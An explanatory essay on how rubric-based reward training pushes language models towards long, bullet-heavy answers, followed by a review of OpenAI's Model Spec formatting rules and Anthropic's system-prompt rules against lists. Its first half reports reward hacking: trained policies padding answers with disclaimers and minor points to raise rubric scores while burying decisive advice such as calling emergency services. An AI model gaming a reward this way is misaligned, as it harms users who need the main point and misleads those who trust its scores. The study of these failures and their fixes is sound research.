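Developers can write down what a good answer needs and reward only that, instead of training on votes. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues proposed such a method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), partly because reward models trained on preferences overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting. But most rubric criteria reward an answer for containing something, so an answer can usually score higher by containing more.

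### How rubric-based training works

In maths and programming, software can check answers, so training can reward the right ones. Medical advice has no such check. Gunjal and colleagues therefore gave language models about 40,000 medical and science questions with reference answers and had them write a rubric for each question. The models labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid) and gave it a weight.

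One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The rubric gave 5 points for using the right formula and 5 for recommending a cautious dose of about 150 milliequivalents. Three Important criteria, worth 3 or 4 points each, covered the reason for starting with a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's measurements. An Optional criterion gave 2 points for explaining what one of those measurements meant.

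During training, the policy writes 16 answers to the same question. A judge, GPT-4o mini in these experiments, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

    reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A training procedure called GRPO then compares the 16 rewards. It makes the policy more likely to write answers that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write those that scored below it.

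For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the original weights with a fixed scale: 1.0 for an Essential criterion, 0.7 for an Important one, 0.3 for an Optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall. In their instructions for writing medical rubrics, they called an answer invalid if it missed an Essential point. But because the weights are added together, an answer can make up for that point exactly by meeting one more Important criterion and one more Optional one.

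Rubrics did improve results. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test based on medical conversations and doctors' criteria, than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, but most later work uses the weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have also used rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data, though they often document this only partly.

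### How minor points can outweigh the main one

If a user tells an assistant that their kitchen smells of gas, a rubric might offer a maximum of 12 points, with 3 for telling the user to go outside and phone the gas emergency line from there, and 1 for each of nine other criteria. Four of these cover other immediate steps: putting out flames, leaving the light switches alone, opening the windows and turning off the gas at the meter. The other five cover background, such as common causes of leaks, the symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning and how often to service a boiler.

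Here is one answer:

> Put out any flames, don't touch the light switches, open the windows and turn the gas off at the meter. Then go outside and phone the gas emergency line from there.

The first answer meets the decisive criterion and four others, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A second answer has sections on causes, health risks and maintenance, and gives three of the four immediate steps, but it never tells the person to leave or phone anyone. It meets eight of the minor criteria and scores 8/12, or 0.67. If these two answers were the whole group, GRPO would make the second more likely and the first less likely.

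*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a reason to expect training to produce answers like the second one. Meeting a criterion earns the same points however hard it is to meet. Deciding how urgent a medical case is takes reasoning that a small model may not manage reliably, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. The easiest way for a model to raise its score is therefore to add items like the reminder.

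Before training anything, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Adding a risky test that the patient didn't need didn't lower the reward, because no criterion penalised it.

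### Why most criteria reward adding something

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two kinds. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by stating something, such as three symptoms of a disease, and an absence-based criterion by leaving something out, such as a false claim. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

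They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical rubrics and compared how well its answers met each type of criterion before and after training. The first five types in the table are presence-based.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
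| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in disclaimers. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question, so the policy can learn to add it everywhere.

The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but can't list every way it might be bloated or misleading. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues used probably made this worse. They suggested an Optional criterion for conciseness, "if brevity is valued", worth 1 or 2 points, while an Essential fact was worth 5. They also suggested starting Pitfall criteria with "Does not mention", which penalises omissions and so rewards answers for including more.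 Removing the Pitfall criteria made no difference to the trained model's score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at writing these criteria because it takes experience to predict which mistakes will matter.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the original's on 78.4% when they judged without them. The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

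Factual correctness also fell, from 4.85 to 4.00, but part of that drop may come from how the judges scored it. Their scale counted false claims, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same share of its claims were false. Answers that met more presence-based criteria did contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it biases the comparison against long lists.

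Some rubric training goes wrong simply because the judge makes mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the training judge on medical prompts, it often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a passage that was merely on the right topic. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. But the 85.8% and 78.4% results come from the run with the better judge, so more accurate checking didn't solve the problem.

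*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an even larger gap between score and quality. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. They scored its answers for coverage, using detailed criteria like those in training, and for appropriateness, using criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, answers were about four times as long, and coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

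In one case, the trained model first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. In another, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever," and the model answered with 10,890 characters, failing both of the doctors' criteria for that message. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. A frightened parent could miss the most important sentence in such a long answer, even if everything in it were true.

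A language model judged appropriateness, though it agreed with doctors nearly as well as they agreed with one another. When a second judge from the same family as the training judge did the scoring, the fall was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8. The fall in appropriateness is therefore more certain than its size.

The damage also varied by subject. On a broader test of appropriateness, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing. The researchers couldn't explain why writing improved. Medicine may be an extreme case because so much can depend on one piece of advice.

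### Rubrics that require headers and lists

Some rubrics explicitly require formatting. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints two examples from RubricHub, a public collection also used by Mahmoud's group and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The first is for a question about the probability that a die lands on a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. Only 2, 4 and 6 qualify, so the answer is one half. Yet one criterion requires "at least four clearly numbered sections with descriptive headings", while another requires the explanation to be concise.

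The second rubric is for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One of its 16 criteria requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A parent would probably be content with "Mostly between one and four years old, and most often at two or three." On a plain reading, that answer meets four of the 16 criteria.

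A rubric can also require a closing summary. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a language model to rewrite a rubric for answering a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The new version was meant to discourage padding, but an answer still failed the communication part if it ended without a summary of the key safety message.

Formatting criteria like these are a minority. The same researchers classed 7.2% of their medical criteria as formatting. The "style and communication" category in Mahmoud's table has 11.3% of the weight, but it also includes requirements such as plain language. A vaguer criterion may have more influence if it appears in many rubrics. Yang and colleagues give the example of "well-organized", which a model could satisfy on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary. Training would then reinforce that opening thousands of times, whatever the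 question. If answers also had a section for each group of facts and a standard disclaimer at the end, they would all follow the same template.

### From long answers to Markdown

These studies measured coverage, length and quality much more carefully than formatting. Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring formatting, describing their model's answers late in training as mostly "repeated headers and placeholder lists" with little content. In science, every answer from that stage hit the length limit. This is direct evidence that rubric training can end in empty formatting, but they give no counts of headers or lists, and most commercial assistants don't write answers this degenerate.

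The link between rubrics and ordinary, tidy bullet lists is an inference. A list is an easy way to meet twenty loosely related criteria because the model can add an item without connecting it to the others. A judge checking one criterion at a time can also find a labelled item quickly, and many LLM judges already have a format bias. A model rewarded for covering more would therefore plausibly write more lists.

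Two results from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that the rubric itself mainly rewards content. Adding only the name of a topic to a medical answer earned nothing, so a bare header probably wouldn't either. Adding material at the end of an answer raised the reward by 41.4 points, and working similar material into the answer raised it by 40.3, though only 35 medical prompts allowed a fair comparison. If the reward is much the same, a policy may produce lists because they are easier to write or because it already tended to.

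A more direct test would have a judge score the same facts, written once as prose and once as bullets, against one rubric. Counting headers and list items throughout training would then show whether any difference in reward affects what the policy writes.

### Attempts to fix rubric rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which changes how the points add up. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every requirement in the group. In the gas example, the decisive criterion and the four other immediate steps could form one group worth 7 points, and the background could form another worth 5. The short answer would still score 7/12, but the long one would lose the whole first group and score 5/12.

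Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that forfeits the group's points whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers compared ProRubric with several simpler changes:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
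| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Making the answers shorter barely helped, since the main point can be hard to find in a medium-length answer too. The revised weights tripled the value of critical criteria and gave formatting criteria no points, but they didn't help either. The researchers changed several weights at once and tracked quality and length, so we can't tell from the result whether the answers became plainer.

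Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the scores for each criterion. The table partly supports both explanations. Grouping the original criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised it by 8.2. That criterion is close to what the appropriateness test measures, so part of its gain may come from optimising for the test. Still, combining the two changes gave the best result.

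None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so covering another group still raises the score. If the background in the gas example were worth more than the immediate steps, the long answer could again score higher. Users sometimes want breadth, and ProRubric did slightly worse than the plain sum on a test of broad research questions.

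Imitation did better on appropriateness, scoring 66.3 when the same researchers trained a copy of the model to reproduce ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Choosing good answers with a rubric therefore seems fairly safe, and the trouble starts when a model is trained for hundreds of steps to raise the score. Imitation did, however, lower the model's score on a difficult science test by 5.1 points.

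Yang and colleagues still add up the scores for each criterion, but they make the rubric less predictable. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, dropping the same ones for all answers to a prompt. A stock summary that satisfies "well-organized" then earns points only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B and had a stronger judge score its answers to new questions throughout training.

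| Training | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Half dropped at random | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after performance peaked. Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more, by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same trick. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

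Stopping training at the best point would have preserved more quality than dropout did, but the training judge's score can't be used to identify that point because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less probability the model assigned to a rubric-guided answer when it wasn't given the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, so developers can use it to detect when training has stopped helping, though it can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

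Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing criteria before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In their example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

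The same procedure could catch misplaced formatting if the model looking for defects counted a four-section answer about a die as defective. Rubrics suit this because a developer can write a different one for each prompt, requiring continuous prose for a condolence letter and numbered steps for assembling a shelf. A judge can check for headers more easily than for most of the faults that rubrics miss.

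## What model specifications have said about formatting

A rubric covers one prompt, but some developers also publish a specification that describes how their models should behave in general and can include rules about formatting. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since 2024, moving from a simple on/off setting for Markdown towards letting the model decide when to use it.

Any formatting rule has to account for whether the display can show Markdown, which is information the developer usually has and the model often lacks. It also has to account for whether a list or header would improve a particular answer, which depends on what the person asked and what they will do with the answer.

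### The 2024 switch

The first draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, published in May 2024, described a setting called "interactive". It was on by default, which meant the assistant would use Markdown, write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. With the setting off, the assistant would keep formatting to a minimum and return only the requested content. OpenAI was still building support for the setting at the time.

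Only OpenAI or a developer could change the setting, but an instruction in the request could override any part of the resulting style, so a ChatGPT user could still ask for plain paragraphs. If the user and the developer disagreed, the developer's instruction took precedence.

The model needed only the setting's value, on or off, which the software supplied. A developer whose program put answers straight into a database could turn the setting off and then test whether the answers still contained stray hash signs or a "Sure!"

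But the switch tied formatting to conversation, so neither setting suited a text-message service, which needs an assistant that asks clarifying questions and never uses asterisks. The switch also applied the same Markdown default to every chat, whether someone wanted a few words for a sympathy card or a packing list.

OpenAI explained why it wanted defaults using the example of a request for code with no other context. The assistant could return only the code or add an explanation. In principle, it could decide which to do from the general aim of being helpful, but OpenAI thought this was impractical to do on the fly and that users would benefit from a stable default.

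OpenAI intended researchers and data labellers to use the draft as a guide when they created data for training on human feedback. A rule about Markdown could then influence which answers the labellers preferred. OpenAI had not yet used the draft this way, though parts of it came from documents it had used for this purpose.

### Guessing who will read the answer

In its February specification, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to tell from the request whether a person or a program would receive the answer, and to assume a person by default. A developer or user could indicate that the answer was for a program by supplying a data format for the output, or by asking for something like "just the code, with no formatting".

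In one example, a developer asks for a basic web form "with no markdown formatting". The good answer is the code alone, because a program may insert it directly into a file. If the developer leaves out those words, the good answer begins with "Sure!" and puts the code in a Markdown block.

Guessing that a program will read the output is reasonable when the request is for code. It is less reasonable for the text-message service, whose developer asks for no Markdown because customers' phones can't display it. OpenAI wanted models to ask clarifying questions only when they were talking to a person, so a model that took "no Markdown" to mean "a program will read this" might stop asking customers which order they meant.

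The same version added a section called "Use appropriate style". In its announcement, OpenAI described it as default guidance on formatting and delivery, from "neat bullet points" to voice conversations, meant to make responses clear and usable.

Some sample answers elsewhere in the February version make finer distinctions than the rule about people and programs. OpenAI gave a bulleted list as the good answer to a request for witty podcast names, since the user wants options to choose from. For a user who is bad at drawing faces, the good answer is several paragraphs, which suggest practising one feature at a time and then explain how the proportions of the skull fit in. A person reads both answers, so the difference in format comes from the request.

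Another user's father died last year, and their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The good answer is again in paragraphs, but it follows an order that clinicians have objected to in other models' replies. It moves from sympathy to a support group, a therapist, a journal, a photo album and a tree before offering to listen.

### Markdown unless otherwise specified

By October 2025, OpenAI had a rule that outputs should be in Markdown "unless otherwise specified", with an extension for mathematical notation. The rule listed headings, tables and bold among the features the assistant could use, but its only example was a sentence and an equation giving the derivative of x², with no heading. The rule specified a notation but not how much formatting to use, so an answer in plain paragraphs also complied.

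In a separate rule on how much formatting to use, OpenAI wanted bold, italics and bulleted lists "used judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". It also wanted a direct answer to a question, "rather than a list of facts". For example, an assistant asked for the capital of France should name Paris and leave out the country's history and cuisine.

The word "judiciously" left most of the decision to the model, and the only stated purpose of formatting was to make text easier to scan. That suits someone looking for a setting on their phone, but the rule was less helpful for text that people read from beginning to end, such as a sympathy card.

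Other parts of the October version discouraged some of the usual template without mentioning Markdown. OpenAI told the assistant to avoid repeating information it had already given, which would rule out many closing summaries. It also discouraged excessive disclaimers, which rubric training can encourage, and recommended producing things the user could use immediately, such as a complete email. An email with raw asterisks isn't ready to send, but the Markdown rule made no exception for text that the user would paste somewhere else.

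For text sent through the API, "unless otherwise specified" left it to the developer to mention that asterisks would appear as asterisks.

### What a guideline is

OpenAI gave every instruction one of five levels of authority. Both of these formatting rules were guidelines, which had the least authority of any rule in the Spec. The table shows what it takes to override a default at each level, though instructions from a higher level can also override it.

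| Level | What can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | A system message from OpenAI |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the developer |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or a hint in the context |

OpenAI's example of a hint is a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which overrides a guideline against swearing even though the user never mentions swearing. By the same reasoning, a user who mentions that they will send the answer as a text message has overridden the Markdown default. Someone chatting about their day in short, lower-case messages has also overridden it, at least for headers.

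OpenAI put as many rules as it could at this level to give users the most control. But a hint works only if the model detects it. A model with a strong tendency to use lists may still answer a casual message with a list, and it is hard to prove that the model broke a rule.

A rule called "Have conversational sense" was one level higher than the Markdown guideline, so it should have taken precedence if the two conflicted. It called for short, conversational answers when the user wanted to chat or try out an idea, and for longer ones on complicated topics or step-by-step advice. It didn't mention formatting, but a model that followed it would rarely have needed headers in small talk.

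Explicit instructions could also conflict. Suppose a company that runs a help service tells the model to put every answer under headings, and a customer asks for plain paragraphs because their screen is small. The company's instruction outranks the customer's, so the model keeps the headings unless the company evidently meant them only as a default.

Under this ordering, the ChatGPT user whose numbered lists returned after about three messages should not have seen them again. A user's instruction stayed in force until a later one replaced it or made it irrelevant, and in doubtful cases the model was to assume that the earlier context still applied. The model's own messages had no authority, so a list in one answer was no reason to put a list in the next. OpenAI's rules already covered this complaint, but the model didn't follow them. In very long conversations, lists may also return because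 ChatGPT has cut older messages to make room, and the user may not know that the instruction is gone.

### The change in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. The release note, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, doesn't list the deleted rules, so it doesn't show whether Markdown is still the default notation.

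OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the general reason for the change. As models become more capable and their actions have larger consequences, OpenAI wants them to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the aim as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

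Several of the remaining principles affect formatting. The most specific are in a new section on using context, which covers earlier conversations, stored memories and files. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that the model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. For example, a request for a table comparing three phones should not lead the model to use tables when the user later asks about something unrelated.

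This protects users from an accidental preference for lists, but it can work against people who dislike them. A user who asks for one email without bullets hasn't said anything about next week's email. If the model uses bullets by default, the user may have to ask again each time, or know to say "always".

Cornelißen reports that a preference inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction with the same or higher authority. A user who asks for paragraphs should get them, even if their past conversations suggest that they like bullets. The same applies when a developer asks for plain text because the display can't show anything else.

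OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America. This matters when the user is not the reader. For example, a manager who likes bullets in every answer might ask for a letter to an employee whose child is ill, but the norms for such a letter don't favour a list. The principle about norms is not specifically about formatting, but this is a natural use of it.

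Adapting to people's preferences is hard because general preferences are a large part of why the habit arose. A model that applied voters' average taste to everyone would keep using lists. To do better, it has to work out what each person wants for each message, and at the start of a first conversation it has little evidence besides the message itself.

OpenAI treats some other defaults as firmer than those for style, where the model may act on a guess about the user's taste. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks they would like to hear. Allowing guesses about formatting seems reasonable, since an unwanted bullet does less damage than flattery and the user can see it at once.

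### The rules and the models

In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, and changing it doesn't by itself change a model that has already finished training.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model in ChatGPT, on 28 May 2026 to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The Model Spec had included a rule to use formatting judiciously since at least October 2025. The notes also describe revisions of the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly on other matters, such as conversations with teenagers, but mention no change to the formatting rules. OpenAI seems to have reduced the bullets by changing the model to fit its existing rule.

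According to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on the day it published the new Spec, making it more concise for people on the free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after that date could easily mistake the effects of this update for those of the new Spec.

OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods to teach models the five values and has promised to share results later. So far, there is little evidence about whether the new approach to style improves formatting.

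### Whether all of it was style

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to what OpenAI had classed as style, writing that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." Mowshowitz points out that the deleted material included "love humanity" and "be curious", which had been whole sections at the user level, and would have given them more authority.

Mowshowitz's objection also applies to some of the advice that affects formatting, though it wasn't about bullet points. A default notation for text is clearly a matter of style, but a rule to answer a question directly instead of listing facts changes what the answer contains. Choosing a list over a paragraph also changes the content when the list drops the explanation of why the mould grows on one wall. Conversational sense partly means noticing when someone wants company more than information. If OpenAI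 treats all of this as a user's taste in presentation, it may lose some guidance about how to be useful.

The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and notes that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. A capable model following the broader values could also behave as the deleted sections described.

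### Fixed defaults and judgement

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Spec as a deliberate mixture of background values and "explicit, legible rules", because different parts of a model's behaviour need different handling. The revision that October moved style towards the values. Other developers face the same choice, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues wrote *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) partly because there was so little independent guidance on writing these documents.

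A fixed default is easier to test, because a program can search a thousand answers for hash signs and asterisks. Developers can also build software around it, and GPT-5's API drew complaints when a default changed without warning. OpenAI likewise argued in 2025 that writing its defaults down made behaviour more predictable and still left developers free to change them.

Judgement suits more situations than rules do, because nobody can write a rule for every kind of letter, question and mood. But a model told to use judgement still has the habits it learned from votes and rubrics, so the instruction helps only if training has also taught it when a list is out of place.

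Judgement is also harder to check. Asking people or language models which answer has better formatting brings back the format bias that caused much of the problem. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in 2025 that it was publishing the prompts it had used to test models against the Spec. A similar set for formatting could pair requests that need the same facts in different forms, such as a checklist of funeral arrangements for the family and a message to a cousin who asked what is happening. A program could then check whether the model used a list for the family and sentences for the cousin.

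A fixed default with an explicit override still seems best for the notation, because the developer knows whether the screen can show Markdown and the model doesn't unless someone tells it. The amount of formatting is better suited to the model's judgement, but the model then needs good examples of difficult cases. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples because their answers are too obvious to teach much.

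A more useful example is someone who writes late at night that their mother has just died and asks what they have to do now. They may well need a short numbered list of the calls to make in the morning, but the condolences don't need a header.

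## Anthropic's system prompt rules against lists

Anthropic gives the model a long system prompt at the start of every conversation in Claude's apps. A change to this prompt takes effect in the next conversation, whereas OpenAI has to train a model to behave as its Model Spec describes. Anthropic used the prompt to discourage lists, then loosened those instructions for its newest models in 2026. One critic has argued that the stricter version helped make Claude's prose worse.

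Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. Anthropic's archive of these prompts goes back to July 2024.

### How the rules changed

*Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, a blogger's review of the archive, reports that Anthropic eventually removed its detailed Markdown specifications but kept its rules about lists. By autumn 2025, Anthropic was telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to leave lists out of small talk, emotional conversations and advice, and to write reports, documents and explanations in prose. Both rules allowed lists if the user asked for them. The table shows these two rules through later prompts.

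| Date of prompt | Model | Reports and explanations | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | No lists unless asked | No lists unless asked |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | No lists unless asked | Prose, as in any ordinary chat |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | No lists unless asked | Prose, as in any ordinary chat |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Lists where they help clarity | No separate rule |
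| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Lists where they help clarity | No formatting |
| 9 November 2026 | Opus 4.8 | No lists unless asked | Prose, as in any ordinary chat |
| 9 November 2026 | Opus 5 | Lists where they help clarity | No separate rule |

Anthropic didn't relax the rules for all its models at once. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, Opus 5 had permission in July to use lists for clarity, more than five weeks before Fable 5.1 did. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) still has the strict ban in a version from 9 November. The company had updated that prompt with the names of its newest models but kept the ban, so it seems to choose the rule to suit each model.

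### The rule for Opus 4.7

The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), has one of the fullest versions of the ban on lists. Anthropic told Claude to use the least formatting that kept an answer clear and to answer simple questions in sentences. In reports, documents, technical documentation and explanations, Claude was not to use bullets, numbered lists or excessive bold "anywhere" unless the person asked for a list or a ranking. Lists within prose were to be written as part of a sentence, as in "some things include: x, y, and z".

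Anthropic also told Claude never to use bullets when it declined a task, because the extra care could make the refusal easier to take. A bulleted refusal may feel like a policy notice. If a person asked for no formatting, Claude always had to comply.

The prompt also allowed lists when an answer had many sides and a list was "essential" to express them clearly. This exception can conflict with the ban. Suppose someone asks for a help page on resetting a router, which takes seven steps, and doesn't ask for a list. The ban applies because the page is technical documentation, but numbers are close to essential for steps like these. A model that gave the ban priority would give a worse answer by writing the steps as a paragraph.

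Each bullet Claude used had to be at least one or two sentences long unless the person wanted something shorter. This rule suits explanations but works poorly for shopping lists, where most items need only a word or two.

Anthropic's pattern for lists inside sentences works for three ingredients, but it can also reduce the explanation of the mould on the bedroom wall to "Causes include: tightly sealed windows, condensation, and a cold north wall." That sentence follows the pattern but leaves out the same connections between the causes as the bullets did.

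### Why Anthropic would use a prompt

Correcting a habit through training takes new examples or preference pairs, another training run, and tests to check that nothing else has got worse. Editing a prompt takes much less work and is just as easy to undo. Anthropic published a prompt for Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026 without changing the model (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). A prompt also lets a company make one model behave differently in different products.

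A system prompt rule may sometimes exist because training didn't fix a habit. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, uses the term "hot fix" for a line that tells Claude to avoid the word "honestly", and guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late. Bullets could also be hard to train out, since votes and rubrics keep rewarding them.

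System prompts can change what a trained model does. In safety tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt than through the API with no system prompt. Anthropic's prompt pages give no similar figures for formatting, which would show how much the rules about lists affect the model's answers.

### What the prompt can't reach

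A developer who uses Claude through the API doesn't get these rules. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the current index to the archive, says that changes to the app prompts don't apply to the API. Someone building a text-message service therefore gets Claude with whatever formatting habits it learned in training, and has to write their own rule against asterisks. A user who likes Claude's plain style in the app may also find a different style in another company's product built on the same model.

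Even in the apps, the published rules may not be the ones that apply. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It keeps the versions for other chats private. Willison also found that Fable 5.1 could describe instructions missing from the published prompt, and the model attributed them to extra blocks for particular features and tools. A model's description of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, but this one fits Anthropic's statement.

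Long conversations may also weaken the rules. In the autumn 2025 prompts, Anthropic warned that Claude might forget its instructions over a long conversation and that Anthropic could attach a reminder to the user's message. Newer models may do better, as Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes strong retention of instructions during tasks that last several days. But a model can keep to the goal of a long programming task and still use bullets late in a casual conversation.

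### Lists disguised as paragraphs

Breunig argues that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

An invented example shows what this kind of writing is like. Someone has put a new chain on an old bicycle, and it keeps slipping. They ask an assistant why. Here is an answer in list-like prose:

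> The chain is new. The rear sprockets are old and worn. Slipping happens under load, mostly on hills. Chain wear affects sprocket wear. Replacing the sprockets is recommended. Regular chain checks extend sprocket life.

Putting a hyphen in front of each sentence would turn this passage back into a list, and the sentences could go in almost any order. The reader learns that the sprockets are worn, but not why a new chain would slip on them when the old one didn't. Since the trouble began when they fitted the new chain, they could reasonably conclude that the chain is faulty and send it back.

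A real rewrite has to supply what is missing:

> Your old chain stretched and wore the rear sprockets to match, so the new chain doesn't fit them and slips when you push hard. Replacing the sprockets should fix this, and changing the next chain sooner would keep it from ruining them too.

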